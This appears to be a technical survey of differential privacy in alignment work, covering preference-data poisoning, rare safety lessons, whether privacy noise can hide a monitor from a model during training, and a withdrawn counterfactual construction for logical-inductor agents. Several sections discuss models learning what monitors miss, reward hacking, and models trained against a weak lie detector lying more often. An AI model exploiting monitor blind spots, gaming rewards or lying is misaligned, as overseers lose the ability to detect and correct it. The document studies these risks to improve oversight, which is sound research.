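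These guarantees are weak against poisoning. At ε = 4, they allow one corrupted record to raise a probability from 0.1% to 5.5%, and with two corrupted records they no longer limit that probability at all. Wu and colleagues also set δ to 1/n, much larger than is usually advised, but they note that a smaller δ would increase ε only slightly.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, apply differential privacy only to the reward model. They freeze an existing language model and train a single linear layer on its internal features to predict people's choices. For each user question, an unmodified language model writes N candidate answers and the reward model picks the best. This selection causes no further privacy loss, by the post-processing rule. The linear layer also suits DP-SGD because its gradients have a known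 maximum length, so clipping rarely distorts them.

Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The private reward model agreed with people's choices in 58.9% of test pairs at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that also train the language model privately scored 52% to 53%, where guessing would score 50%. But the scores measure different things, because they checked which answer the reward model rated higher and, for the other methods, which answer the language model was more likely to write. A language model can write good answers even if it doesn't give the preferred answer in a pair the higher probability.

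Their theory explains why a stricter ε reduced accuracy so little. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss from limited data is d/n and the loss from privacy is d/(n²ε²), where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, the privacy loss is 1/8,000 of the loss from limited data. Cho and Sun think the frozen features are what limits the accuracy.

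This design also limits poisoning, regardless of ε. If the unmodified language model writes a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, eight candidates include a harmful one at most 0.8% of the time, so no reward model can pick one more often than that, even if an attacker wrote every preference label. The limit does not help with mistakes the language model makes often. In an example from the paper, a user asks for a company founder's phone number. The system returned an invented number with two or four candidates and refused only with eight or more.

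### When privacy noise makes corrupted labels worse

Some methods protect only the label, meaning which of two answers a person preferred. Each labeller's device can flip some choices at random, a technique called randomised response, and the developer then corrects for the flips.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, proved that it matters whether an attacker corrupts the labels before or after this step. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and an attacker changes a random 5% of the labels to B:

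- If the attacker acts before randomisation, the true share falls to 66.5%. Randomisation shrinks the lead of A over B by a known factor and the correction restores it, so the developer estimates 66.5% on average.
- If the attacker acts after randomisation, the correction also magnifies the attacker's changes. At ε = 1 it multiplies the lead by 2.16, and the estimate is 63.6%. At ε = 0.1 it multiplies the lead by 20, and the estimate is 19%, so the developer concludes that most people prefer B.

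The second case can arise when a dishonest labeller skips the randomisation and sends a chosen answer. Stronger label privacy then gives the attacker more influence. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* finds the same difference between the two orders for linear models, under both RLHF and DPO. Zhou and colleagues report that if a trusted developer instead collects the true labels and adds noise centrally, the effects of privacy and corruption are only additive.

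Their algorithm changes the loss function of an existing preference-training method. The usual logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one wrong label can have a very large effect when the model is confident. Their algorithm replaces this loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which is never more than 1. This change gives useful error bounds even for complex models. The results are theoretical and assume each label is corrupted independently with probability at most one half.

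### Errors that most labellers share

None of these methods corrects an error that most labellers make. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. In a dataset of 32,000 comparisons, about 19,200 then contain the error, and differential privacy does not stop a model from learning a pattern that so many records share.

Randomised response would lead the developer to estimate 60%, which correctly measures what people chose. Splitting the data would put the same majority in nearly every shard, so the models would agree on the flattering answer, and the certificate would show that an attacker needs many corrupted examples to change it. Cho and Sun's theory defines the true reward by people's choices, so within that theory a shared preference is never an error. Labels from a monitor (a person, model or test that looks for misbehaviour) raise the same problem, because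 the monitor may make the same mistake every time.

Noise can still reduce how strongly a system exploits such errors. The more candidate answers a reward model chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one that it overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, add random noise to each score before the choice. In their analysis, which assumes that the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the average overrating of the chosen answer levels off as the number of candidates grows, whereas without noise it keeps increasing. In their experiments on mathematics and general knowledge questions, adding candidates eventually worsened selection without noise but did not harm selection with noise.

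The same noise gives differential privacy for the preference data if the developer knows a limit on how much one person's data can change any score. Nobody has a useful limit for a reward model trained in the ordinary way. The noise also doesn't correct shared errors. If the reward model prefers flattery, noisy selection still favours flattering answers, though less strongly. To find such an error, the developer needs other evidence, such as expert-checked answers.

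### Rare lessons are lost too

The bound on the influence of corrupted records also applies to useful ones. Suppose only five training examples teach a model to refuse an unusual dangerous request, and that without them it would refuse 0.1% of the time. With differentially private training at ε = 1, it will refuse at most about 15% of the time, ignoring δ. A model may refuse more often if it can generalise from other refusals, but then it did not depend on the five examples. Splitting the data has the same drawback. Among 500 models trained on separate shards, at most five see any of the examples, and the rest outvote them.

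Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed this effect for DP-SGD in a small image network. Each class in their model has a common and a rare kind of example, which the network recognises by different features. Their upper limit on the error includes a term for privacy noise, which is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,F},$$

where γ is the group's share of the training data, Λ depends on how much clipping shrinks its gradients, and F is the strength of its features divided by the noise. For equally strong features, the term is 50 times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up half. Unusual examples with weak features do even worse. Experiments on artificial and real data agreed with the theory.

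Xu and Chen also found that DP-SGD makes networks more vulnerable to small, deliberate changes in their inputs, because the networks learn irrelevant features from the noise. Using DP-SGD to defend against corrupted training data can therefore make a model easier to attack at test time. Pretraining on public data often improves accuracy, but according to Xu and Chen it helps less when the public data have different features from the private data.

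They did not study language models or safety training, but rare safety failures seem likely to be affected in the same way because few examples show them. Developers can avoid some of this loss by training on the unchecked data with DP-SGD and then, without clipping or noise, on trusted examples they have checked themselves. By the post-processing rule, the second stage does not weaken the limit on the unchecked records' influence, as long as nobody used those records to choose the trusted examples. This helps only with failures the developers already know about.

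## Can a model be kept from learning how its monitor works?

A model trained to satisfy a monitor may learn what the monitor misses instead of learning to behave as its developers wanted. Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor out of training and using it only to decide which finished models to keep. Training puts far more information about the monitor into the model than selection does, even when both use the same verdicts. Differential privacy limits how much a computation's output can reveal about its inputs, so it might seem able to make training on a monitor safe.

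### Selecting with a test and training on it

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott gave an example that the 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but 90% of the resulting models are misaligned. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the developer trains a model using a random idea from the list, discards the model if it fails the test, and repeats this until one passes. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. The model the developer keeps therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

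The developer could instead train the model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then avoid the penalty by changing the weights slightly, without making the model aligned. Nearly every model passes, and the chance of alignment probably stays at about 10%. This 10% is MacDermott's guess about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from Bayes' rule.

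Selection is safer than training because it uses little information. A random candidate passes with probability 18%, so keeping the first one that passes amounts to log₂(1/0.18) ≈ 2.5 bits of selection. This can make any type of model at most 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 times as common as it was among the candidates. Misaligned models that pass become that much more common, rising from 9% of candidates to 50% of the models kept. But if one candidate in a million has learned to exploit an obscure flaw in the test, selection can raise the share of such models to at most 5.6 in a million. (The description-length bound for reused test sets relies on the same kind of counting.) Training has no such limit, because it can produce models that random draws would almost never include.

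### Noise weakens the test as well

The developer could try to hide the test by adding noise to its verdicts. With randomised response at ε = 1, the developer sees the test's actual verdict 73% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. An aligned model then appears to pass with probability 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 ≈ 68%, and a misaligned one with probability 32%. A model that appears to pass has a 19% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% without noise.

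A better test would not help much, because under randomised response an apparent pass is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for one model as for another. An apparent pass can therefore multiply the odds that a model is aligned by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The table shows the chance that the selected model is aligned.

| ε per verdict | MacDermott's test | A perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 10.9% |
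| 1 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 31% | 45% |
| 4 | 46% | 86% |
| No noise | 50% | 100% |

The developer could recover the true verdict by drawing the noise many times for the same model and taking the majority, but each draw would use up another ε of the privacy budget. Selection hardly needs noise anyway, because it uses only five or six verdicts on average.

### Which monitors belong in training?

MacDermott acknowledges that selection does not help much when aligned models are rare and the test is poor. The odds of alignment after a pass are

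$$\frac{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned}]}{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned}]}\times\text{the odds before the test}.$$

In his main example, the ratio is 9 and the odds before the test are 1:9, so the odds after a pass are even. If only 1% of candidates are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a candidate that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven such tests raises the chance to 56% if the tests are independent, because each pass doubles the odds, taking them from 1:99 to 128:99. In practice, tests that look for similar signs tend to miss the same models.

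The example also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed test is then evidence against every idea on the list. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until a candidate passes ends up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as with no test.

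Training on a monitor can also be worthwhile if it makes aligned models more common. Suppose it raises their share from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless. The final chance of alignment is then 60%, compared with 50% from selection alone. If the share rises only to 40% and the test is still useless, selection alone is better. If the share rises to 40% but aligned models remain twice as likely to pass, the final chance is 57%. Passing and failing models are close in MacDermott's example, but that does not determine which of these cases applies.

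*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for using some monitors in training and reserving others for evaluation. All alignment training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion of an answer. The essay cites an experiment in which the research group FAR trained models with a lie detector. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning on their own answers lied more than 85% of the time. Lying fell below 25% with a detector that caught more than about 80% of lies, with a strong penalty for diverging from the original model, or with a method that did not train on the model's own newly generated answers. The author considers such results tentative and wants developers to check each new use separately.

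A monitor held back for evaluation is useful only if its errors differ from those of the monitors used in training. Otherwise, a model that has learned what the training monitors miss will also get past the held-back monitor.

Anthropic describes a similar division in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company doesn't use its outer layer of audits and monitoring for training or for developing fixes. When this layer reveals a problem, staff build a small evaluation that reproduces it and test fixes on that. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic warns that a model can overfit to an evaluation it never trains on if developers consult that evaluation often while adjusting the training. It considers the remaining risk low, based on a judgement about its procedures rather than a calculated bound.

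### What reinforcement learning gives away

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns from the score each attempt, or episode, receives. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that all the useful information in this process comes from the scores. If a score is either pass or fail, an episode provides at most one bit.

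One of their experiments used 7,500 maths problems, with four answers per problem and three passes through the data, giving 90,000 scores. A score provides a full bit only when passing and failing are equally likely. Even if the model had passed 95% of the time throughout, the scores would have contained about 26,000 bits, compared with the 2.5 bits of selection in MacDermott's example. A bound that allows probabilities to grow by a factor of $2^{26{,}000}$ is too loose to rule anything out. If the developer uses the monitor as a differentiable penalty, each training step can reveal more, because the model receives a direction of improvement as well as a score.

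Limiting how much of the model can change does not solve this problem. Morris and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on these problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits). The model probably had most of the necessary skill already. Similarly, a model that already knows about a monitor may need only a small change to start using that knowledge.

Adding noise to each score mainly slows this learning down. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable grader and finds that the outcome depends on

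$$J=\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{correct}]-\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{incorrect}].$$

Training gradually eliminates incorrect answers if J is positive, but incorrect answers take over if J is negative. Randomised response at ε = 1 multiplies J by 0.46, so it never changes the sign. The model therefore still learns the right behaviour where the monitor is right, at about half the speed, and still learns the wrong behaviour where the monitor consistently favours it.

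*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reaches a similar conclusion. Random errors mostly delay learning, while wrongly rewarded answers that a model can find and reproduce lead to stagnation or collapse. According to the review, the evidence is strong only in a narrow range of settings. It adds that random errors lower final performance when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

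Fixed errors can do more damage than randomised response. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), incorrect annotations in the training data reduced performance by up to 11.4%. These annotations are wrong every time the problem comes up, whereas randomised response draws new noise each time, and the noise averages out. For the same reason, randomised response cannot hide the monitor from the model for long.

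An error that affects a small share of a large training run can still affect many scores. Developers often try to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before answering, so that the CoT stays useful for monitoring. Anthropic reported that in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had exposed this reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists an earlier error that affected less than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking as 1.5%. The review notes that the scale of OpenAI's training is commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot convert this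 percentage into a number of episodes. In a hypothetical run of ten million episodes, the three shares would be 800,000, fewer than 1,000, and 150,000 episodes, respectively.

### The monitor as the protected record

To hide the monitor with differential privacy, the protected record has to be the monitor itself or its verdicts. Protecting the training examples would not help, because the same monitor grades all of them. Let $m$ and $m'$ be any two monitors that could grade a training run, and let $A$ be the training procedure. The monitor is hidden if, for every such pair and every set $W$ of possible finished models,

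$$\Pr[A(m)\in W]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(m')\in W]+\delta .$$

By the post-processing rule, the privacy guarantee would cover everything the model does after training, as long as it never interacts with the monitor again. The model could still learn about the monitor from other sources, such as a published description in its training data.

The definition also limits how much the model can learn from the monitor. One possible $m'$ is a monitor that passes everything, from which the model learns nothing. If the real monitor is hidden, training on it can have little more effect than training on this one. Suppose 10% of models would be aligned without any monitor. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, training on the real monitor can raise this to at most 27%, however good the monitor is and however long training lasts. Differential privacy cannot hide the monitor's blind spots without also limiting what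 the developer can teach, because the model learns both from the same verdicts.

A developer could instead protect single verdicts, so that neighbouring datasets differ in the verdict on one episode. This is much easier, but a blind spot usually affects many episodes. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one verdict weakens to 1,000ε for a blind spot that affects 1,000 verdicts.

To protect the whole monitor, the developer has to add up the privacy loss over every graded episode. The table shows how much noise randomised response would need to keep the total at ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

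| Verdicts | ε per verdict | Chance that a reported verdict is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.0027 | 50.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00027 | 50.007% |

Selection needs about six verdicts in MacDermott's example, and even those would be only slightly more accurate than coin flips. If the developer used ε = 1 for each of a million verdicts, the total ε would exceed 460,000 even with the best possible accounting.

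Adding noise to the monitor only once would avoid this accumulation. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) studies how groups of agents can hide their reward functions, the rules that score their actions, from observers. Of its two methods, adding noise to the reward functions before planning was more practical. By the post-processing rule, the agents can then plan for as long as they like without weakening the guarantee. Similarly, a developer could train a model on a fixed, noisy copy of a monitor and keep the original for evaluation.

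The copy would still need too much noise to be useful. Suppose a monitor gives a verdict of 0 or 1 in each of 10,000 situations. Two monitors can disagree in every situation, which puts their verdicts a straight-line distance of 100 apart. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each verdict needs a standard deviation of about 370. A model could also learn the noisy copy's blind spots, although these would reveal little about the original monitor.

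A more promising approach would be to average the scores of many monitors and add noise to hide each one's contribution. The model could then learn what most of the monitors agree on, but little about the blind spots of any single one. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the noise added to each average has a standard deviation of 1, a run of 10,000 episodes would need about 370 monitors for ε = 1, and a million episodes would need about 3,700. The monitors would need to have different blind spots, because the noise does not hide one that most of them share.

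### How close is existing work?

No published scheme appears to have a useful proven bound on what a language model can learn about its monitor during reinforcement learning. The case for using differential privacy here so far rests on an analogy with reused test sets. Existing schemes either protect a different record or apply to much simpler systems.

*Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces* (Wang and Hegde, 2019) uses the closest definition. The protected record is the whole reward function, and two reward functions are neighbours if they never differ by more than 1. Any two monitors whose scores lie between 0 and 1 are therefore neighbours. The algorithm learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, and adds a smooth random function to this estimate during training.

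Wang and Hegde note that DP-SGD would need much more noise for this purpose than for ordinary training, because a change in the reward function can affect every reward in every batch. In their own method, the noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so 10,000 updates need ten times as much noise as 100 if the other settings are fixed. Their main algorithm describes each situation by a single number between 0 and 1, which is far simpler than a language model's inputs, and the proof that it still performs well covers only a finite set of situations.

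*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether private training hides a reward function in practice. The experiments used 24 small grid worlds, where an agent has to find a rewarding path to a goal, and eight private training methods with ε between 0.1 and 10. An attacker who knew the grid and the agent's trained behaviour tried to work out the rewards. The attacker's error was about the same at every ε as it was without any privacy.

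This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee covers only reward functions that are close together. An attacker may still be able to tell very different ones apart. For some methods at ε = 0.1, the noise had a standard deviation of more than 94,000, yet repeated runs gave practically identical reconstructions in most of the cases Prakash and colleagues checked. They had fixed the random seed, which may explain this puzzling result, so the experiment needs to be repeated with independent noise.

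*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) objects to the whole approach. Infinitely many reward functions can express the same preferences, so an observer can learn what an agent wants without finding its exact reward function. Two functions with similar values may also rank courses of action differently, so a small numerical difference can matter a great deal. Similarly, a model can benefit from knowing where a monitor is lenient without knowing the monitor's exact scores.

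For language models, both Cho and Sun, and Jain and colleagues, protect the human preference data used to train a reward model, not the reward model itself. The result closest in purpose to hiding a monitor from a model is Jain and colleagues' proof that noisy selection of answers can exploit a reward model's errors only up to a limit. In one of their examples, a single preference record can change a score by at most 0.1, and the reward model's typical error is 0.35. At ε = 0.8, the noise has a scale of 0.25, and the average overrating of the chosen answer levels off at 0.35²/0.25 = 0.49.

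In this example, privacy has almost no downside, because a noise scale of 0.25 is also about the best for limiting reward hacking. Protecting the whole reward model would make selection much less effective. If its scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing the model could change a score by 1 instead of 0.1, so the noise scale would have to be 2.5. An answer with the highest possible score would then be only 1.5 times as likely to be selected as one with the lowest, compared with 55 times at a scale of 0.25. This guarantee would cover one selection, and each further selection would add to ε. The language model is frozen in this scheme and learns nothing from the scores, so the result does not show what would happen if a developer trained on them.

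## Can privacy define what would have happened under another action?

Differential privacy compares an algorithm's output with what it would have been if one record had been different. In 2018, Nisan Stiennon tried to use a privacy condition to define the harder counterfactual of what would have happened if an agent had taken another action. Stiennon later withdrew the proposal because the condition also allowed absurd answers.

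### Changing a record and learning a record

Researchers long disagreed about whether differential privacy assumes that records are independent. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the dispute to a confusion between causing and learning. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that either both have the disease or neither does, and that the survey publishes the number of cases with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5.

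- If Ada's record changes and nothing else does, the count moves by 1, so any output becomes at most $e^{0.5}$ ≈ 1.65 times as likely.
- If someone learns that Ada's record is positive, they also learn that Byron's is. The expected count is then 2 higher than if hers were negative, and an output can be $e^{1}$ ≈ 2.72 times as likely.
- If Ada's genes had been different, Byron's would have been too, and the limit is again 2.72. If only Byron's genes had been different, Ada's would have stayed the same, and the limit is 1.65.

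Differential privacy guarantees the first of these limits without any assumption about how the records are related. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(D = d) means setting a variable D to the value d from outside, whatever normally determines it. Tschantz and colleagues prove that an algorithm with output O is ε-differentially private exactly when

$$\Pr[O=o\mid do(D_i=d)]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O=o\mid do(D_i=d')]$$

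for every record i, all values d and d′, every output o and every population from which the other records might come. In one direction, the usual definition holds for each possible set of other records, so it also holds on average. In the other, one can pick a population in which the other records have fixed values, and the average reduces to the usual definition. If "do" is left out, so that the inequality is about learning a record, differential privacy implies it only under an extra assumption, for example that the records are independent or that the observer already knows all the others.

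Interventions also make sense for values that never occur. Probability theory does not define what follows from an event of probability zero, but anyone with a program can run it on any input. Suppose a program publishes a coin flip unless two particular records both have the value 2, in which case it always publishes 0. If nobody in the real population has that value, changing either record alone doesn't affect the output. The program still isn't differentially private, and the causal definition rules it out because that definition has to hold for every population.

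Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, find the same split in US discrimination law. Disparate treatment, which concerns whether a person's race or sex caused a decision, corresponds to differential privacy. Disparate impact, which concerns whether decisions affect groups unequally, corresponds to statistical nondisclosure, an older goal under which an observer should learn nothing about a person from an output. When Datta and colleagues model a hiring program, they change only the entry for race in its input. If the person's actual race had been different, their spouse, address and job would probably have been different too.

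Differential privacy is little help in working out what would follow from a different action in the world. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Bob, who joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two then connect. Removing Bob's records leaves their link in place, but the link would not exist if Bob had never joined. Working this out requires a causal model of how people make friends. Once someone has specified what changes and what stays fixed, differential privacy can limit the size of the effect, much as researchers report a relative risk in a medical trial. Tschantz and colleagues think this is why the definition has been useful outside privacy.

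### An agent that can predict its predictor

An agent that chooses between actions needs to know what would happen under each one. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them, and it is mathematically false that it takes another. The action follows from the program itself, so there is no outside input to change to get a different action.

Stiennon worked on a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

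| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the philosopher Gary Drescher's problem Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor did. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning without simulating the agent in detail, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that could not simulate the predictor might have got $1,000,000.

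orthonormal's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) shows that the kind of advantage matters. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the agent searches a limited number of proofs from the stronger axioms of set theory. The agent can then prove that the predictor's conclusions are true, so it can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it does so. If the two swap roles, the agent has unlimited time but cannot prove that the predictor is reliable. It works out what the predictor did, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. One could argue that two boxes are the right choice for an agent with no proof that its predictor reasons consistently.

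### Logical inductors and actions not taken

Stiennon's agent forms its beliefs with a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. It works like a stock market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The share's price on day n is the probability $P_n$ that the inductor gives the statement. A slow process adds newly proved statements each day. The market counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

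For example, if the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for large n, a trader could profit by selling such shares every day, so the price has to approach 10 cents. The market can also price statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". Traders would buy this statement below 50 cents and sell it above, so its price settles very close to 50 cents, which corresponds to a probability of about one half. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and can be computed, but their algorithm is far too slow to use.

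A logical inductor gives a joint probability for an action A and a payoff U, so an agent could try to estimate what an action would bring by conditioning on it:

$$P_n(U=u\mid A=a)=\frac{P_n(U=u\text{ and }A=a)}{P_n(A=a)}.$$

This fails once the agent is nearly sure that it will not take the action, because both numbers on the right are then close to zero and a tiny error in either can change the result completely. Garrabrant and colleagues list such questions as an open problem. Before 1994, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, the probability that it is false goes to zero in the limit, and nothing guarantees that an inductor's probabilities conditional on its being false are reasonable.

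*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a severe example of this problem. An agent may take either $5 or $10. One very rich trader bets that the agent will receive $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent trusts the market prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet is correct, and the second is void because the agent did not take the $10. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bets every day, so the agent never learns that taking the $10 would earn it more.

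The usual remedy is exploration, where the agent acts at random on, say, 1% of occasions to collect evidence about every action. But a predictor cannot foresee a random choice. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that normally takes one box will find the closed box full on the rare days when it takes both boxes at random. It learns that taking both brings $1,001,000 and switches to doing so. The predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a day.

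### Stiennon's construction

Stiennon's first idea was to make exploration predictable:

1. Go back to an early stage k of the inductor, at which it does not yet know what the agent will do on day n.
2. Decide whether to explore, and with which action, by a rule that looks random at stage k but that later stages can work out.
3. For any action that the agent almost certainly won't take, use the payoff that stage k expects if the agent explores and takes that action.
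4. Take the action with the highest expected payoff.

The predictor works at stage n − 1, so it knows by then whether the agent will explore. The expected payoff at stage k is therefore about $1,000,000 for exploring with one box and $1,000 for exploring with two, so the agent takes one box.

The drawback is that stage k knows nothing the agent has learned since. Stiennon illustrated this with a bit X that looks like a coin flip both to stage k and to the predictor, but which the agent knows on day n. If X is true, taking two boxes pays an extra million:

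$$U=10^6\cdot P_{n-1}(A=1)+10^3\cdot[A=2]+10^6\cdot[A=2\text{ and }X].$$

A is the number of boxes taken, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The closed box contains a million dollars times the predictor's probability that the agent will take only that box. The best plan is to take two boxes exactly when X is true. The predictor then gives one-boxing a probability of 50%, and the agent averages $1,000,500, slightly more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box.

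An agent that relies on stage k cannot carry out this plan. If X is false, it should take one box and get $500,000. But stage k assigns X a 50% probability, so by its estimate taking two boxes has an expected value of $1,000 plus $500,000, or $501,000, and the agent takes both.

Stiennon's solution combines the two stages. Stage k supplies the payoff for each action and each value of X, and stage n supplies the probability of each value:

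$$E_n[U\mid A=a]:=\sum_x E_k[U\mid A=a,\ \text{explore},\ X=x]\;P_n(X=x\mid\text{explore}).$$

If X is false, taking both boxes is now worth only $1,000, and the agent takes one box. If X is true, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,501,000, so the agent takes both.

The formula relies on X being independent of A at stage k. Most information is not like this, since almost anything the agent learns by day n may be correlated with what it will do. For the general case, Stiennon replaced X with a new variable Y that has to meet two conditions:

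- From the viewpoint of stage k, given that the agent explores, Y is independent of A.
- Given A, Y carries as much information about X as possible. It reaches the maximum when A and Y together determine X.

Stiennon called this a differential privacy problem, in which Y should reveal as much as possible about X while keeping the action secret. Exact independence is stricter than what differential privacy usually requires, and is equivalent to ε = 0 and δ = 0. An algorithm that had to meet this standard for all its data could not release anything useful, but here only the action has to stay hidden.

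To build Y, Stiennon repeatedly takes the least likely remaining combination of an action and a value of X, matches it with an equally likely slice of every other action, and gives all the matched slices the same label. Suppose X is true 30% of the time when the agent takes one box and 60% of the time when it takes two. The procedure can produce these three labels:

| Label Y | Probability under either action | X with one box | X with two boxes |
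|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | True | True |
| 2 | 30% | False | True |
| 3 | 40% | False | False |

Each label is equally likely under both actions, so the label gives no information about the action. The label and the action together determine X. Suppose the agent takes one box and X is true. Then the label must be 1, so X would also have been true if the agent had taken two boxes.

But the procedure doesn't fully determine the matching. It could equally have matched the 30% of one-box cases where X is true with two-box cases where X is false. X would then be false under both actions in another 10% of cases, and false with one box but true with two in the remaining 60%. These labels also meet both conditions. With them, an agent that takes one box when X is true would conclude that X would have been false if it had taken two.

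### Why it failed

The flaw is clearest when A and X are independent fair coins. The obvious choice is Y = X, which is independent of A and carries all the information about X. But Y could also be "X xor A", which is 1 if the two coins differ and 0 if they match. This Y is a fair coin whatever A is, so it is also independent of A. A and Y together determine X, so Y also carries the maximum information about X given A. But if Y stays fixed while A changes, X has to flip, even though the two coins are independent.

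In the two-box problem, suppose X is false and the agent is about to take one box. With Y = X xor A held fixed, X would be true if the agent took both boxes. Stage k assigns taking both boxes a value of $1,001,000, but the correct value is $1,000. The agent will therefore want to take both boxes, as though its choice could make X true.

Stiennon had also stated a theorem that, for some logical inductor, the agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same action, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. When withdrawing the proposal, Stiennon explained that the theorem and the examples work only if Y carries as much information as possible about X without conditioning on A. This change rules out X xor A, the bad choice here, because it reveals nothing about X by itself.

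It also makes the result depend on how someone describes the agent's information. If they use the bit X′ = X xor A, the new rule selects Y = X′, and changing the action flips X again. Listing both bits does not help, because each then carries one bit of information about the list and the rule does not favor either one. Stiennon therefore conceded that making X "sufficiently rich" was not enough.

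Replacing exact independence with ordinary differential privacy would not have fixed the construction. X xor A is independent of A, so it satisfies differential privacy at ε = 0 and at every larger ε. The construction fails because independence is an associative condition, in the sense of Datta and colleagues, and the agent needs a causal one.

### Thin and thick counterfactuals

Nisan Stiennon then illustrated what was missing with a simpler example. Someone guesses heads, and the coin lands tails. The natural answer is that the coin would still have landed tails if they had guessed tails, which keeps the coin's result fixed. But one could instead keep fixed whether the guess matched the coin. The actual guess was wrong, so a guess of tails would also have been wrong, and the coin would have landed heads.

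Stiennon calls either answer a thin counterfactual. Given an action A and another variable C, a thin counterfactual is a variable Z that is independent of A and, for each action, corresponds one-to-one with C. One then keeps Z fixed and changes A. With two actions, there are two ways to match the outcomes of a fair coin and 6! = 720 ways to match those of a fair die.

A thick counterfactual is a thin one plus a reason to prefer it. Pearl's causal models provide such reasons because they specify which variables determine others. A logical inductor gives only a joint distribution, and according to Stiennon nobody had formalised a thick concept for that setting. One reader suggested keeping the simpler variable fixed, but admitted that any ranking by simplicity is somewhat arbitrary, since one can take X xor A as basic and define X from it. Another pointed out that a guess spoken before the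 toss might physically disturb the coin. Stiennon replied by asking whether the answer would change if the guess came after the toss.

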